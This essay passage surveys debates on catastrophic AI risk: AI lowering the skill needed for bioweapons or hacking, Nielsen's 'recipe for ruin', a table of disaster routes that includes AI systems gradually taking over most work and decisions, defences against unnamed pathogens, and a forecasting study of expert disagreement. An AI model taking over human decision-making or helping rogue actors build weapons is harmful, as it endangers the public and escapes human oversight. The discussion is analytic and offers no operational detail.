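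Other dangers don't require AI that is faster or smarter than people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rogue actors could cause a catastrophe more easily if many people could use AI systems with the skills of a hacker or a virologist. Human experts already have many of those skills, but few of them want to kill millions of people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI.

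| How AI might cause a disaster | What it would need |
|---|---|
| It wins suddenly by a method that people could never have found or understood | Tasks that humans could never do |
| It finds a cheap and terrible weapon before people do | A discovery that nobody has made yet |
| Many AI systems gradually take over most work and decisions | Speed and numbers |
| It helps a small group make a pathogen or attack computer systems | The skills of existing experts, at low cost |

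The cheap weapon is the hardest of these to classify. Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could build something that would destroy the world. He calls an easy method for doing this a recipe for ruin. Whether one exists depends on physics, not on AI.

Nielsen takes his example from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a single crystal of "ice-nine" turns all the water it touches into more ice-nine and freezes the oceans. Some people reply that if such a crystal were possible, one would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring. Water molecules in the oceans have fallen into a vast number of arrangements, but even a fairly simple crystal could be too unlikely to have formed by chance, and someone might still be able to design it.

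If a recipe for ruin exists, people might eventually find it too. An AI would be dangerous because it found the recipe first or gave it to someone who wanted to use it. It wouldn't need to do anything that people could never do.

### Preparing for a threat that nobody can name

The dispute about missing examples matters more when people decide how to prepare. They can work out what they need against a threat they can describe, but not against a technology that nobody has thought of. RAND, for example, studied defences against three imagined pathogens: one that spreads very quickly, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists and multiplies in the environment. It examined the requirements and costs of respirators, air cleaning and other protection.

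But people can defend themselves against a weapon without having imagined it. An air filter can remove a virus that nobody has seen before, and RAND also considered detection networks that work without anyone specifying the pathogen in advance. Vitalik prefers this kind of general protection, which he compares to putting armour on the sheep rather than hunting down all the wolves. Such protection has limits, since air filters do nothing against a threat that isn't airborne.

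Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better when it is possible, but notes that we deal with murder by catching murderers, since we can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AI systems are trustworthy. If that worked, people wouldn't need to know which methods an untrustworthy system would have used.

Someone who expects attacks that people could never foresee has more reason to slow AI down or control it than to prepare for particular weapons, while someone who expects only faster versions of familiar attacks has more reason to build defences. They could still agree on a lot. Vitalik, for example, is fairly hopeful about defence but also wants to slow down superintelligent AI, and thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware might be the best way to do it.

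### What changes people's minds?

Arguments seem to change few people's minds about AI risk. Nielsen spent several months reading about the subject and discussing it with people, and found that they changed their minds about details but rarely about whether the risk was large. Those who did change their minds about the size of the risk usually did so because their friends thought differently. He contrasts this with physics, where the evidence soon persuaded nearly everyone that moving clocks run slow. He doesn't blame the people he talked to, since he thinks the arguments on both sides are weak and the problem is extremely hard.

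In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, Gavin Runeblade suspected that people who argue about how AI might attack are really arguing about how much smarter it will be. That would explain why detailed scenarios persuade so few people. Someone who expects AI to be only slightly smarter than people can find a flaw in any plan, while someone who expects it to be vastly smarter will assume it would fix the flaw.

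Scientific American mentions surveys in which AI researchers said human extinction was a plausible result of AI. Their answers show how worried they are but not which arguments convinced them.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. One group was made up of experts who were worried about it, and the other was mainly superforecasters who were not. The worried group put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently cripple civilisation by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

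The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. They expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group saw 40%. So they seem to have disagreed less about what AI could eventually do than about how soon it might do it.
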